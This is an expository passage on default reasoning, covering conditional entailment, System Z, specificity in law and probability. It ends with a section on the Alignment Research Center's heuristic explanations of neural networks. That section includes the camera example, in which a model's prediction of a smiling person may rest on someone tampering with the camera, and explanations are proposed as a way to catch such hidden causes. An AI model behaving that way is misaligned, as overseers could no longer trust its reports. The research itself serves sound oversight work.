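"Birds fly" must meet at least one of the two requirements. Otherwise "penguins are birds" would rank both below and above "penguins do not fly", so each would rank below itself, which no admissible order allows. Suppose "birds fly" ranks below "penguins are birds". The other requirement then places either "birds fly" or "penguins are birds" below "penguins do not fly", and in both cases "birds fly" ranks below "penguins do not fly". The same reasoning works if we start with "birds fly" below "penguins do not fly". "Birds fly" therefore ranks below both penguin defaults in every admissible order.

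The smallest admissible order contains only the two rankings we have derived. The defaults about penguins need no ranking between them, and "birds have wings" needs no rank at all, since an ordinary bird that flies and has wings satisfies every default.

We can now list the worlds in which Tweety is a penguin.

| World | Defaults it breaks |
|---|---|
| Winged bird, does not fly | birds fly |
| Wingless bird, does not fly | birds fly, birds have wings |
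| Winged bird, flies | penguins do not fly |
| Wingless bird, flies | penguins do not fly, birds have wings |
| Not a bird, does not fly | penguins are birds |
| Not a bird, flies | penguins are birds, penguins do not fly |

The world where Tweety is a winged, flightless bird is preferable to all the others. It violates only "birds fly", while the world where he is a wingless, flightless bird also violates "birds have wings". Each remaining world violates at least one of the penguin defaults, which rank above "birds fly". So Tweety is a bird that does not fly but still inherits the default that birds have wings.

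If we know only that something is a red bird, there is a world in which it is not a penguin, has wings and flies. This world violates no defaults, so it is preferable to any world that violates one, and we conclude that the bird flies.

### When several orders are admissible

In Tweety's case a single smallest order is enough, but the requirement sometimes leaves a choice between orders. Suppose board members normally attend Monday's meeting, committee members normally attend Tuesday's, and people on both normally miss at least one. The first two defaults together conflict with the third, so at least one of them must rank below it, but it can be either one.

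If Nora is on both, we can conclude that she attends exactly one meeting. A world where she attends both breaks the third default, and whichever order we use, we prefer some world that breaks only a single lower-ranking default. A world where she misses both breaks more defaults than necessary. But no answer about which meeting she attends holds under every order, so conditional entailment leaves this open.

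Conditional entailment is similarly cautious in the simpler case of Dick, who is both a Quaker and a Republican. A Quaker can be a pacifist without being a Republican, and a Republican can be a non-pacifist without being a Quaker, so each default tolerates the other and no ranking is required. The two worlds that each violate one default are incomparable, so nothing follows about whether Dick is a pacifist.

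### Students and the point of the requirement

Fred's case has the same structure as Tweety's. If we replace "penguin" with "student", "bird" with "adult" and "flies" with "employed", the same derivation ranks "adults are employed" below both defaults about students. Fred is therefore an adult and unemployed, which is Poole's answer, whereas CP1 makes the case a tie.

One objection to CP1's tie was that it leaves the default about students unable to support a conclusion even about an ordinary student. Under conditional entailment that can't happen. If a default's condition is all we know, its conclusion always follows, and the proof shows why the requirement on orders has the form it does:

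1. Suppose we know only that Fred is a student, and take any world in which he has a job. That world breaks "students are unemployed".
2. Collect all the defaults that do not rank below "students are unemployed". This set must tolerate it, because otherwise the order would have to rank one of them below it.
3. So there is a world in which Fred is an unemployed student and no default in the set is broken. Every default that this world does break ranks below "students are unemployed".
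4. This world is preferable to the one in which he has a job, which therefore isn't preferred.

The intermediate claim that Fred is an adult matters to the proof only because it brings the defaults into conflict. The proof does not depend on anything specific to students or on how many steps separate them from employment.

If the defaults include both "students are normally employed" and "students are normally unemployed", no priority order is admissible, because each default would have to rank below the other. On Dung and Son's reading, every conclusion then follows, because there is no admissible order under which it could fail. They would prefer to draw neither conclusion about employment. One can also take the lack of an admissible order as a sign that the defaults were written wrongly.

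### System Z and the drowning problem

Pearl had earlier (1990) used toleration in a simpler method called System Z, which sorts the defaults into levels. Level 0 contains every default that the whole set tolerates. We then remove those, put every default that the remaining set tolerates on level 1, and continue until none are left. System Z ranks each world by the highest level on which it breaks a default, and worlds with lower ranks are better. It gives the same answers as rational closure, which Lehmann and Magidor (1992), in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, developed independently of probabilities.

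In Tweety's case, "birds fly" and "birds have wings" are on level 0, and the two penguin defaults are on level 1. Even in the best case, a penguin that doesn't fly violates "birds fly". A penguin that also violates "birds have wings" ranks no worse, because both defaults are on the same level. Flightless penguins with and without wings therefore tie, and we can't conclude that Tweety has wings. Researchers call this the drowning problem, in which an exception to one default also blocks every other default on its level, even unrelated ones.

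System Z's levels also create preferences between unrelated defaults. *Default Reasoning from Conditional Knowledge Bases* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz, 2000) adds two defaults, that metal-winged objects normally fly and that light objects normally fly, and considers a light penguin with metal wings. The paper treats the case as ambiguous, because penguins are exceptional birds but nothing makes them a special kind of metal-winged object. System Z nevertheless puts the new defaults on level 0, below "penguins do not fly", and so entails that the penguin does not fly.

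Conditional entailment requires no such ranking. A flightless penguin that is neither light nor metal-winged breaks neither of the new defaults, so they tolerate "penguins do not fly". The world where the light, metal-winged penguin flies breaks the penguin default. The world where it doesn't fly breaks three defaults, but of these only "birds fly" has to rank below the penguin default. Neither world is preferable, so conditional entailment leaves open whether the penguin flies.

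Two other methods count broken defaults, and both still conclude that Tweety has wings. Lexicographic entailment compares the number of broken defaults level by level, starting from the highest. Maximum-entropy entailment gives each default a weight and adds up the weights of the defaults a world breaks. In the example, "penguins do not fly" has weight 2, and each of the three defaults in favour of flight has weight 1. If the light, metal-winged penguin does not fly, the broken defaults total 3. If it flies, they total 2, so the method concludes that it flies. If the penguin had metal wings but was not light, the totals would be equal. The table shows what each method concludes, with "open" where neither answer follows.

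| Question | ε-entailment | System Z | Lexicographic | Maximum entropy | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do penguins fly? | no | no | no | no | no |
| Do red birds fly? | open | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Do penguins have wings? | open | open | yes | yes | yes |
| Do light, metal-winged penguins fly? | open | no | no | yes | open |

Conditional entailment differs from the counting methods in the last row. Counting methods can let several weak considerations outweigh a strong one, or use levels to choose between unconnected defaults, and conditional entailment does neither. Whether this is an advantage depends on how much one wants an answer, but if the aim is specificity alone, there is no more specific information here to prefer.

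Later work has mostly tried to repair System Z. An early example is Boutilier (1992), whose method has been described as very similar to conditional entailment. *Reasoning in Defeasible Description Logics with System W and Lexicographic Inference* (Casini, Haldimann and Meyer, 2025) extends two of the repairs, System W and lexicographic inference, to description logics, which are languages for describing classes of things and the relations between them. System W uses System Z's levels, but compares which defaults two worlds break, not just the levels of those defaults. It prefers one world to another if, at the highest level where they break different defaults, the first breaks a proper subset of those the second breaks.

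That is close to the way conditional entailment compares worlds, and it supports the conclusion that Tweety has wings, since {birds fly} is a proper subset of {birds fly, birds have wings}. But System W still takes its priorities from the levels. On the highest level where the two worlds differ, the world where the metal-winged penguin doesn't fly violates no defaults, while the world where it flies violates the penguin default. System W therefore concludes that it doesn't fly, just as System Z does, so fixing the drowning problem doesn't by itself remove the unwarranted rankings.

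Other recent papers look for a general property behind the wings example. Once we know that Tweety is a bird, the default about wings shares nothing else with the defaults about flight, and conclusions about one shouldn't depend on the other. This is an instance of conditional syntax splitting, the principle that parts of a set of defaults should be separable even if they share some vocabulary. Beierle, Spiegel and colleagues note in *Conditional Syntax and Semantic Splittings of Strongly and Weakly Consistent Belief Bases* that System Z violates this principle. In *c-Core closure and syntax splitting for conditional belief bases*, Wilhelm, Kern-Isberner and Beierle (2026) present another method that satisfies the principle and therefore avoids drowning.

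### Working with arguments instead of worlds

Geffner and Pearl also gave conditional entailment an argument-based proof procedure, in which the priority order determines which counterarguments an argument can withstand.

One argument concludes that Tweety has wings because penguins are birds and birds have wings. The only counterargument that matters consists of "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly". Tweety is a penguin, so he doesn't fly, and since birds fly, he can't be a bird. But "birds fly" ranks below "penguins are birds" in every admissible order, so this counterargument fails and the argument for wings stands. This is the same result the table of worlds gives, but we reach it without listing any worlds.

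The counterargument uses "birds fly" backwards, inferring that something is not a bird because it does not fly. Geffner and Pearl write defaults as ordinary conditionals with an added assumption that the case is normal, so the defaults can be contraposed, as in Poole's system. The priority order makes this harmless for Tweety, but not in every case.

Prakken's example of Bob, who killed an attacker while defending himself, shows the difference. "Killers are guilty" has to rank below "those who kill in self-defence are not guilty". It need not rank below "those who defend themselves against an attacker act in self-defence", because all the defaults can hold when someone defends himself without killing anyone. In one of the two preferred worlds, Bob acted in self-defence and is innocent, which breaks the default about killers. In the other, he is guilty and did not act in self-defence, which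 breaks the default about people who defend themselves. So conditional entailment leaves his guilt undecided. Prakken had objected to this sort of backwards argument in Poole's system, and deriving priorities from the whole set of defaults doesn't eliminate it.

### The amount of computation

To show that a conclusion does not follow, one must find an admissible order and a preferred world in which the conclusion is false. This requires a search for candidates and, for each candidate, a second search to check that no other world is preferable. Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved that deciding conditional entailment is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class of problems with this nested form that most computer scientists believe to be harder than the problems in NP. Conditional entailment had the highest computational complexity of the methods they compared.

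The complexity result holds even if the language is restricted so that each default goes from a conjunction of simple statements to one simple statement or its negation, and the strict rules are Horn clauses. Under the same restriction, System Z and ε-entailment take only polynomial time, and Reiter's default logic also becomes easier than conditional entailment. Lehmann and Magidor had counted tractability among the advantages of rational closure.

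Conditional entailment is harder to compute than System Z, lexicographic entailment and maximum entropy because it leaves many worlds incomparable, which is also why it leaves the metal-winged penguin undecided. The other three systems put all worlds on a single scale, so a program can use binary search to find the best position that fits the facts, then test whether the conclusion holds there. Under conditional entailment there is no single best position to find, and the search can break up into exponentially many separate searches.

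Lexicographic entailment falls in between. It needs polynomial time plus repeated calls to an NP solver, and this complexity seems to stay the same when the language is extended. *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026) shows this for a logic for reasoning from several points of view, where one call to the ordinary algorithm is enough. Conditional entailment has also been extended to statements that bound a conditional probability, such as "at least 95% of birds fly". Lukasiewicz, in *Probabilistic Default Reasoning with Conditional Constraints*, found that this extension behaves much like the original on examples.

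### A student who is not young

The priority order depends on the defaults and the general rules, but never on the facts of the case. Dung and Son argued that this is a mistake. Their example has three defaults: adults are normally married, students are normally not married, and students are normally young adults. It also has a general rule that young adults are adults.

The derivation is the same as for Tweety. "Adults are married" ranks below both defaults about students, and someone known only to be a student is unmarried. Suppose Helen is a student and an adult, but not a young one. She breaks "students are young adults" whether or not she is married. If she is unmarried, she also breaks "adults are married", and if she is married, she also breaks "students are not married". Since "adults are married" has the lower rank, it follows by conditional entailment that she is unmarried.

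Dung and Son think we should draw neither conclusion. The default about students was more specific than the one about adults only because students are normally young adults, and Helen isn't one. The standard methods for inheritance networks, which look for a path from "student" to "adult" that still holds, give the same result.

Geffner and Pearl's motivation for the requirement on orders supports the objection. The requirement is meant to make each default hold when its condition is all we know. We know more than that about Helen, including that she isn't a typical student. The ranking was needed for typical students, and it's not clear why it should also apply to her.

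Their alternative keeps the idea of specificity but makes it depend on which defaults are in use. Suppose we have a set K of defaults. One default is more specific than another relative to K if three things hold:

1. The general rules make their conclusions incompatible.
2. From the condition of the first default, K and the general rules lead to the condition of the second.
3. They do not also lead to a contradiction.

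"Students are not married" is more specific than "adults are married" relative to {students are young adults}, but not relative to the empty set.

A set of defaults can attack a default in two ways. It attacks by conflict if, together with the facts and general rules, it yields the opposite of the default's conclusion. It attacks by specificity if it yields the condition of another default that is more specific than the attacked one, relative to the set. An acceptable set, which Dung and Son call an extension, attacks every default outside it and none of its own members. A conclusion follows if every extension supports it.

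For a student known to be a young adult, the only extension contains the two defaults about students. Replacing "students are not married" with "adults are married" gives a set that attacks itself by specificity. In Helen's case, the facts rule out "students are young adults", so neither remaining default is more specific. Each forms a separate extension. Helen is married in one and unmarried in the other, so neither conclusion follows.

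Simari and Loui's theory, which compares arguments directly, also leaves Helen's case open, but it can lose one conclusion when another is added as a fact. Suppose that the link from penguins to birds is a default and that we know only that Tweety is a penguin. The theory then concludes that he is a bird and that he does not fly. If we add the fact that he is a bird, the argument that he flies no longer needs the link. It then ties with the argument that he does not fly, and the theory no longer reaches that conclusion. Conditional entailment never loses a conclusion in this way, a property called cumulativity. Dung and Son's method also avoids the loss, because the link still holds for Tweety and they count it even when the argument for flying doesn't use it.

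Under Dung and Son's method, however, some sets of defaults have no extension. In one example, six defaults form a circle in which applying any of the three general ones triggers an exception to another. Cumulativity can also fail if a chain of defaults leads back to the denial of its starting point. They proved that both problems disappear for stratified sets, whose statements can be numbered so that every default leads from lower numbers to a higher one. These sets include all acyclic and consistent inheritance networks, on which their method gives exactly the same results as one of the standard path-based methods.

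The number of sets K relative to which one default is more specific than another can also grow exponentially. In one example, 4n defaults produce 2ⁿ such sets. Dung and Son avoid listing them by translating the whole problem into Reiter's default logic, and this translation is polynomial in the size of the rules.

Helen's case is a real counterexample to conditional entailment, but a fairly special one. The problem requires a link that fails while the general default still applies for some other reason. It never comes up if a strict general rule makes students young adults, because a strict link can't fail. It doesn't come up for Fred either, because he is a student who isn't an adult, so the default about adults doesn't apply to him.

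Even that isn't always enough. Ann, the student who turns out to be a minor with a job, meets both conditions. For the default that students pay no tax to hold, some default in the chain from student to adult to job to tax must rank below it, but this can be "adults have jobs" instead of "people with jobs pay tax". If only "adults have jobs" ranks lower, the two defaults that conflict in Ann's case are unranked relative to each other. Conditional entailment therefore draws neither conclusion about her tax, which is the answer Dung and Son wanted. Helen's case is different because the link from young adults to adults is strict, so "adults are married" is the only default that can rank lower.

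The same freedom makes the method weak even before we learn anything unusual about Ann. If we know only that she is a student, it follows that she is an adult and pays no tax, so one of the last two steps in the chain must fail. Which one fails depends on the admissible order, so conditional entailment leaves open whether she has a job. Dung and Son's method yields the conclusion that she does, since no default about students or adults supports the opposite.

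## Is the more specific argument always the better one?

The criteria compared so far differ on which argument is more specific, but all rest on the assumption that the more specific one should win. One reason for this assumption concerns evidence, and another concerns what people mean when they state a rule.

The evidential reason to prefer the more specific argument is that a narrower class usually carries more relevant information. Neufeld and Poole (1987), in *Towards solving the multiple extension problem*, use the example of Dracula, a dead bat. Mammals normally do not fly, bats normally do, and dead bats normally do not. "Mammal" and "dead bat" both lead to the correct prediction that Dracula does not fly, but only "dead bat", which specificity selects, is a good reason for it. What mammals normally do is irrelevant once we know that Dracula is a bat.

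The reason from intention applies best to law. In one of Prakken's 1991 examples, a contract normally binds only the people who made it, but a house lease normally also binds anyone who later buys the house. Every lease is a contract, so if the general rule prevailed, the rule about leases would never change the outcome of a case. Whoever wrote the rule about leases must have meant it to override the general rule. Prakken then added an exception for tenants who have agreed otherwise in the contract, which overrides the rule about leases.

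Continental legal systems generally accept the preference for more specific arguments as a legal principle, known as *lex specialis*. It lets lawyers treat a case as normal until somebody points to an exception, and it makes some conflicts between arguments easy to resolve.

### When the two reasons disagree

Another of Prakken's cases concerns a rented property with a wall near a road. The wall has loose bricks, and there are four defaults:

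- A wall with loose bricks is a maintenance deficiency.
- A wall with loose bricks near a road is a dangerous situation.
- The landlord, not the tenant, must deal with maintenance deficiencies.
- The tenant, not the landlord, must deal with dangerous situations.

The argument that the tenant must act uses both facts about the wall, while the argument that the landlord must act uses only the fact that the bricks are loose. If the rule is that the argument using more of the evidence wins, the tenant must act. Loui's system gives this answer, and so does CP1, because the case has the same form as the one about grandma, grandpa and the cake.

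Prakken preferred the tie that Poole's criterion produces. The fourth rule covers all dangerous situations, whether or not they involve poor maintenance, so we can't assume that its author meant it as an exception to the third. This is a good objection to CP1 when the rules express somebody's decisions, but a weaker one when they describe how things usually go, since nobody intended those rules as exceptions.

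Intention also determines how much of a rule an exception overrides. A sales contract normally obliges the seller to deliver and the buyer to pay, but if the buyer refuses to pay, the seller normally need not deliver. Must the buyer still pay? If we write the two obligations as a single default, the exception defeats all of it, leaving no argument for payment. If we write them as separate defaults, the exception affects only delivery, and the buyer must still pay. Prakken thought the right answer depends on whether the obligations are connected, which is not a question of logic.

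### Higher and later laws

Lawyers have other principles for resolving conflicts that can override specificity. *A logical framework for modelling legal argument* (Prakken, 1993) discusses two of them. *Lex superior* prefers the rule from the higher authority, and *lex posterior* prefers the more recent rule. Lawyers check authority first. If that does not settle the matter, most legal scholars prefer the later rule to the more specific one, although some, including Giovanni Sartor, have argued for the reverse.

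Suppose a constitution gives every person the right to submit a written request to the authorities, and a statute denies this right to prisoners. The statute covers a narrower class of people, but the constitution prevails because it ranks higher.

In Prakken's version of this example, the prisoner sends the request by fax. A lower court has held that a request counts as written only if it comes by ordinary mail, but a higher court has held that a fax counts. Prakken's method first settles whether the request is written, by comparing the two court decisions, and then whether the prisoner may submit it, by comparing the constitution with the statute. Nobody has to decide how court decisions rank against statutes, because the method never compares them.

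To combine several principles, Prakken ranks them by importance and compares two rules by the first. If the rules rank equally under that principle, he compares them by the next one. If they are incomparable under it, the lower principles have no effect.

The difference between "equal" and "incomparable" lets us limit where specificity applies. One might hold that the law of contracts and the law of torts (wrongs such as negligence, for which the victim can claim compensation) are so independent that a specific rule in one cannot set aside a rule in the other. Although both are statutes, if we treat them as incomparable in authority instead of equal, specificity applies within each body of law but not between them.

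Specificity is still useful even though it ranks below other criteria. Gardner's 1987 program for spotting legal issues classified a question as hard whenever two precedents conflicted. Suppose a court held in one case that a request not sent by post was not written, and in another that a request sent by fax instead of post was written. Prakken pointed out that if the two decisions have equal authority, specificity favours the second, so the question is no longer hard.

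### When the ranking is in dispute

People can also disagree about which rule should take priority. Prakken found an example in the Dutch civil code of the time. Under section 1624, if a contract combined a lease of business premises with another kind of contract, the lease rules prevailed. Section 1637c gave the same priority to the rules about labour contracts. If somebody worked for a company and leased business premises from it under one contract, the two sections conflicted. Each section was itself one of the rules it gave priority to, so by its own terms each also prevailed over the other.

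Prakken and Sartor later developed a system in which an argument can conclude that one rule has priority over another, and other arguments can attack that conclusion. *Specificity and context dependent preferences in argumentation systems* (2022) treats specificity as a special case of context-dependent preferences. It describes Prakken and Sartor's system as one of several that need special procedures for preferences derived in this way.

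*Computational Argumentation* (Prakken, 2025) gives an example in which two people disagree about whether newspapers may report a cabinet minister's illness without the minister's consent. One relies on the principle that newspapers may not publish private information against a person's will, and the other on the principle that they may publish anything of public significance. Neither principle is an exception to the other, so specificity cannot rank them. The first person then argues that the illness is unlikely to affect the minister's work, and that in such cases privacy takes priority. This argument is only about how to rank the two principles, but it decides the dispute.

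### Preferences as an input

Many philosophers and logicians regard specificity as one of several grounds for preferring an argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pollock rejected it as a general principle and accepted it only for certain statistical generalizations. He instead compared arguments by strength, and took an argument to be as strong as its weakest premise or step. Gerard Vreeswijk's 1991 argumentation system, like Prakken's, leaves the standard of comparison open, so specificity is only one of the standards it can use.

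Neufeld and Poole distinguish specificity from comparisons by likelihood, cost or severity. Specificity uses information implicit in the statement of the problem, while the others require further knowledge of the subject. This makes specificity a sensible choice when we lack that knowledge, but gives no reason to keep using it once we know more.

General frameworks such as ASPIC+ take the preference between arguments as an input because they have to handle conflicts that have nothing to do with exceptions, such as disagreements between sources of information or between moral views. A framework with specificity built in instead would leave most of these conflicts undecided.

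If the input is a ranking of defaults, it still has to be turned into a ranking of arguments. Pardo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation*, compare two ways of doing this. The weakest-link method judges an argument by its lowest-ranking default, and the last-link method judges it by the last default it uses. One of their examples concerns a dean. All deans are administrators, and there are three defaults, where a higher number means a higher priority:

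- Deans are normally professors (1).
- Professors normally teach (3).
- Administrators normally do not teach (2).

Under the weakest-link method, the argument that the dean teaches has strength 1 and loses to the opposing argument, which has strength 2. Under the last-link method, the first argument has strength 3 and wins. Poole's criterion would give a tie, because "professor" activates only the first argument and "administrator" only the second. Prakken and Sartor argued that the last-link method is right for legal reasoning, and Prakken's treatment of the fax follows it by comparing only the rules that directly support each disputed claim.

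### What should any preference satisfy?

Phan Minh Dung has proposed axioms for how a ranking of defaults determines which arguments attack which. The axioms do not depend on where the ranking comes from. One axiom, effective rebut, covers the simplest conflicts, in which two arguments contradict each other and each uses a single default. The argument with the lower-ranking default cannot attack the other. Under another axiom, context independence, whether one argument attacks another depends only on the rules in those two arguments and how they rank.

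Context independence is harder to satisfy than it looks. Pardo and colleagues proved that no attack relation can satisfy it and also match prioritized default logic, a method that repeatedly applies the highest-ranking default available. One of their examples, with a party in place of letters, shows how the conflict arises:

- Ivan normally comes to the party (1).
- Kate normally comes to the party (1).
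- If Ivan comes, Kate normally stays away (2).
- If Kate comes, Ivan normally stays away (2).

If we first conclude that Ivan comes, the third default becomes available and outranks the second, so Kate stays away. If we first conclude that Kate comes, Ivan stays away. Under prioritized default logic, therefore, they never both come.

If we delete the fourth default, we can start with Kate and then add Ivan, so both may come. For an argumentation system to allow this, the argument that Kate comes must attack the argument that she stays away because of Ivan. If we delete the third default instead, the argument that Ivan comes must attack the argument that he stays away because of Kate. By context independence, both attacks must remain when all four defaults are present. But then both can come, which prioritized default logic rules out.

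A preference based on specificity can also conflict with this axiom. Under generalized specificity, the comparison in Mia's case depends on a default that neither argument contains. But some dependence on context is desirable. If a new general rule makes all liberos eager, the default about eager liberos should stop counting as an exception, even if neither argument uses the new rule.

### What probability supports

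Pollock's special case suggests a way to justify specificity. Suppose most As are Bs, but most things that are both A and C are not Bs. If we learn that something is both A and C, we should conclude that it isn't a B, because the probability that matters for an individual is conditional on everything relevant we know about it.

This does not mean that the more specific default must have the higher probability. Suppose that 95% of birds fly and only 60% of emus do not. The default about birds is the more reliable of the two, but every emu is a bird, so

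P(flies | emu and bird) = P(flies | emu) = 40%.

The probability that Edna does not fly is therefore 60%, and the 95% is irrelevant. The probability of the default about emus must be above one half for its conclusion to be more likely than not, but it does not have to be higher than the probability of the default about birds.

The same reasoning supports Poole's answer about Fred over CP1's tie. If we know only that he is a student, the relevant figure is the proportion of students who have jobs, and the proportion of adults who do is irrelevant. If we also know that he is an adult, we need the proportion of adult students who have jobs. We may not know it, but we can put a limit on it:

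P(employed | student and adult) ≤ P(employed | student) / P(adult | student).

If 20% of students have jobs and 90% are adults, at most 22% of adult students have jobs. The default that students don't have jobs therefore still holds for adult students, however many adults in general are employed.

The guarantee disappears with smaller majorities. If 40% of students have jobs and 60% are adults, as many as two thirds of adult students may have jobs. This is one reason not to read "normally" as "in most cases". Delgrande points out in *What's in a Default?* that standard logics of defaults let us infer from "birds fly" and "birds build nests" that nest-building birds fly. But if 60% of birds fly and 60% build nests, as few as a third of the nest-builders may fly. Delgrande also rejects the reading on which all but an infinitesimal proportion of birds fly, because "birds fly" is true even though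 a significant number of birds don't. The guarantee is therefore strongest on a reading that doesn't fit many ordinary defaults.

The limit also doesn't help when the link between the two classes fails. Helen is a student and an adult, but not a young adult. If 90% of students are young adults and 20% of students are married, all of the other 10% could be married. The default that students are unmarried therefore provides no information about her, which supports Dung and Son's view that we should conclude neither that she is married nor that she is unmarried.

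Longer arguments are less secure still. Suppose that a noisy arrival is grandpa 90% of the time, and that grandpa brings no cake on 90% of his visits. Cake may still be likely after a noisy arrival. If grandpa is noisy on only a tenth of his visits, those may be the visits on which he brings cake, perhaps because he bumps into things while carrying it. So although the argument against cake uses more of the evidence, probability does not guarantee that it is better. Delgrande, following Henry Kyburg, notes that a probabilistic inference leaves the conclusion hedged ("it is probably grandpa"), while default reasoning accepts the conclusion outright. Once the conclusion is accepted, the next step in the argument looks safer than it is.

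Even a strictly narrower class can be misleading if we choose it badly. Suppose all we know about Pete is that he is a bird, and consider the class made up of Pete and all flightless birds. This class is narrower than the class of birds, and almost none of its members fly. By specificity, we should conclude that Pete does not fly, and we could construct such a class for any other bird. Pollock avoided this by limiting the principle to projectible properties, roughly those for which observed cases are evidence about new ones. Membership in Pete's class is not projectible because seeing many flightless birds gives us no evidence about Pete, whereas seeing many flightless emus gives us evidence about the next emu. The philosopher Carl Hempel had earlier required statistical explanations to use a class that no further relevant knowledge about the case would divide into parts with different probabilities.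 Bodanza and Alessio drew on Hempel's ideas when they reconsidered the role of specificity in argumentation.

In practice, we also have to estimate the probabilities, and a narrower class usually provides fewer observations. Suppose we know from thousands of sightings that 95% of birds fly, but don't know that only 80% of a newly discovered kind do. An estimate based on four sightings of the new kind will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. If we used the figure for all birds instead, we would be off by only 15.

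## What is a heuristic explanation of a network output, and when do two of them conflict?

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, each of which combines the values of earlier units using fixed weights. Anyone with the weights can compute the output for a single input, but working out how often the network gives a certain output across all possible inputs is much harder. Running the network on a random sample of inputs reveals little about very rare outputs and doesn't show why the network gives them. A heuristic explanation instead uses the weights to estimate that frequency, presuming that quantities are unrelated until someone shows a relation between them.

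The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions, has worked on this idea for several years. Christiano, Neyman and Xu first set it out for mathematics in general in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

### The presumption of independence

The main example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody can calculate the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime, so we presume the two events are independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives 1/ln²N. This suggests there are about N/ln²N twin primes up to N, and infinitely many in total.

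The same reasoning about x and x + 1 gives the same figure, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only consecutive numbers that are both prime. Once we notice this, we withdraw the estimate. For twin primes, the known relations make less difference. For instance, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, but another relation could still overturn it.

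Even an estimated probability of 100% can be wrong. If we presume independence throughout, we estimate that a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has a solution in positive whole numbers. It has none, because a fixed formula generates every large solution from smaller ones, and there are no small ones to start from. The estimate accounts for chance but not for the possibility that solutions of different sizes are related.

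Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. They called this a heuristic estimator. It has to combine several arguments because each is open to revision, whereas a proof checker needs only one valid proof. They listed six properties the estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. For example, repeating an argument should not change the estimate, and if an argument proves that the quantity is not negative, the estimate should not be negative either.

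Their own candidate, cumulant propagation, works through a calculation step by step. It tracks averages and selected relations between intermediate values, and treats every other relation as zero. An argument is a list of relations to track. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y, which measures how much they vary together, is 0.9, and so is the covariance of Y and Z, but we have not calculated that of X and Z. If we set it to zero, the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is −1.2, which is impossible for a square. If we instead presume that X and Z are related only through Y, their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the estimate is 0.42. So once we know some relations, zero may no longer be a sensible default for the others.

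### From mathematics to networks

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst case of every interaction between its parts, including interactions that make no practical difference. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses a small network that finds the largest of several numbers. Other researchers had proved lower bounds on its accuracy, and shorter proofs gave looser bounds. A heuristic explanation that estimated the error terms instead of bounding them gave an estimate much closer to the true accuracy.

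In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more demanding goal: to match or beat the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a network's output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold. If each holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, the rate is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this rate by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three rates separately would take only about three million. The result depends heavily on independence, because if the three conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

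The center also wants estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that unchecked inputs behave like the checked ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and we then get an output of 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because the checks justify changing the expected output only for those 100 inputs. This is clearly a worse prediction, and Christiano and colleagues accept that sampling provides more convincing evidence in such cases. They object that sampling does not explain the pattern.

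The approach already works well for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), researchers at the Alignment Research Center used a form of cumulant propagation to estimate average outputs without running the networks. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. However, training can create important relations that this method does not track. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the estimator "advice" about which of these relations to add, but finding that advice is still an open problem. Even very small trained networks are difficult, and the center's *AlgZoo* offers models with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases.

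The Alignment Research Center hopes that explanations will eventually help reveal information that a model has but does not output. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling person. It may predict this because it predicts that the person will be in the room, or because it predicts that somebody will tamper with the camera. The prediction is the same either way, but the computation behind it differs. If our explanation of the model's usual predictions relies on a person being in the room, a prediction that it fails to account for would be a warning that this prediction has a different cause. According to the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the center has mostly put it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

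### Surprise accounting

An explanation can be correct and still be a poor one. We could prove that a circuit always outputs 1 by checking every input, but we would then have to wonder why each check happened to succeed. Christiano and colleagues suggested scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the fact in question, minus its own length. They admitted that length is a crude measure, since some steps are more surprising than others. The center later developed the idea into surprise accounting:

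Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing one toss of a fair coin. The center's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. Its two halves feed into a final gate. Each row of the table adds an observation to the row above.

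| Observation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so observing that the final gate is an OR reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3) bits and adds one bit to the explanation. Describing the pattern of NOT gates adds another 15 bits and raises the probability of TRUE only from 0.75 to about 0.78, so it removes barely more surprise than the bits it adds. But combined with the last observation, which adds seven bits, it implies that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. A statement or its negation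 is always true, so no surprise remains.

Surprise accounting lets us compare a long, accurate explanation with a short, rough one on the same scale. It also gives a reason to stop looking for a better explanation. The circuit's designer chose one half at random and built the other by negating it, so there was no further structure to find. In a trained network, it is much less clear how many bits to assign to each observation.

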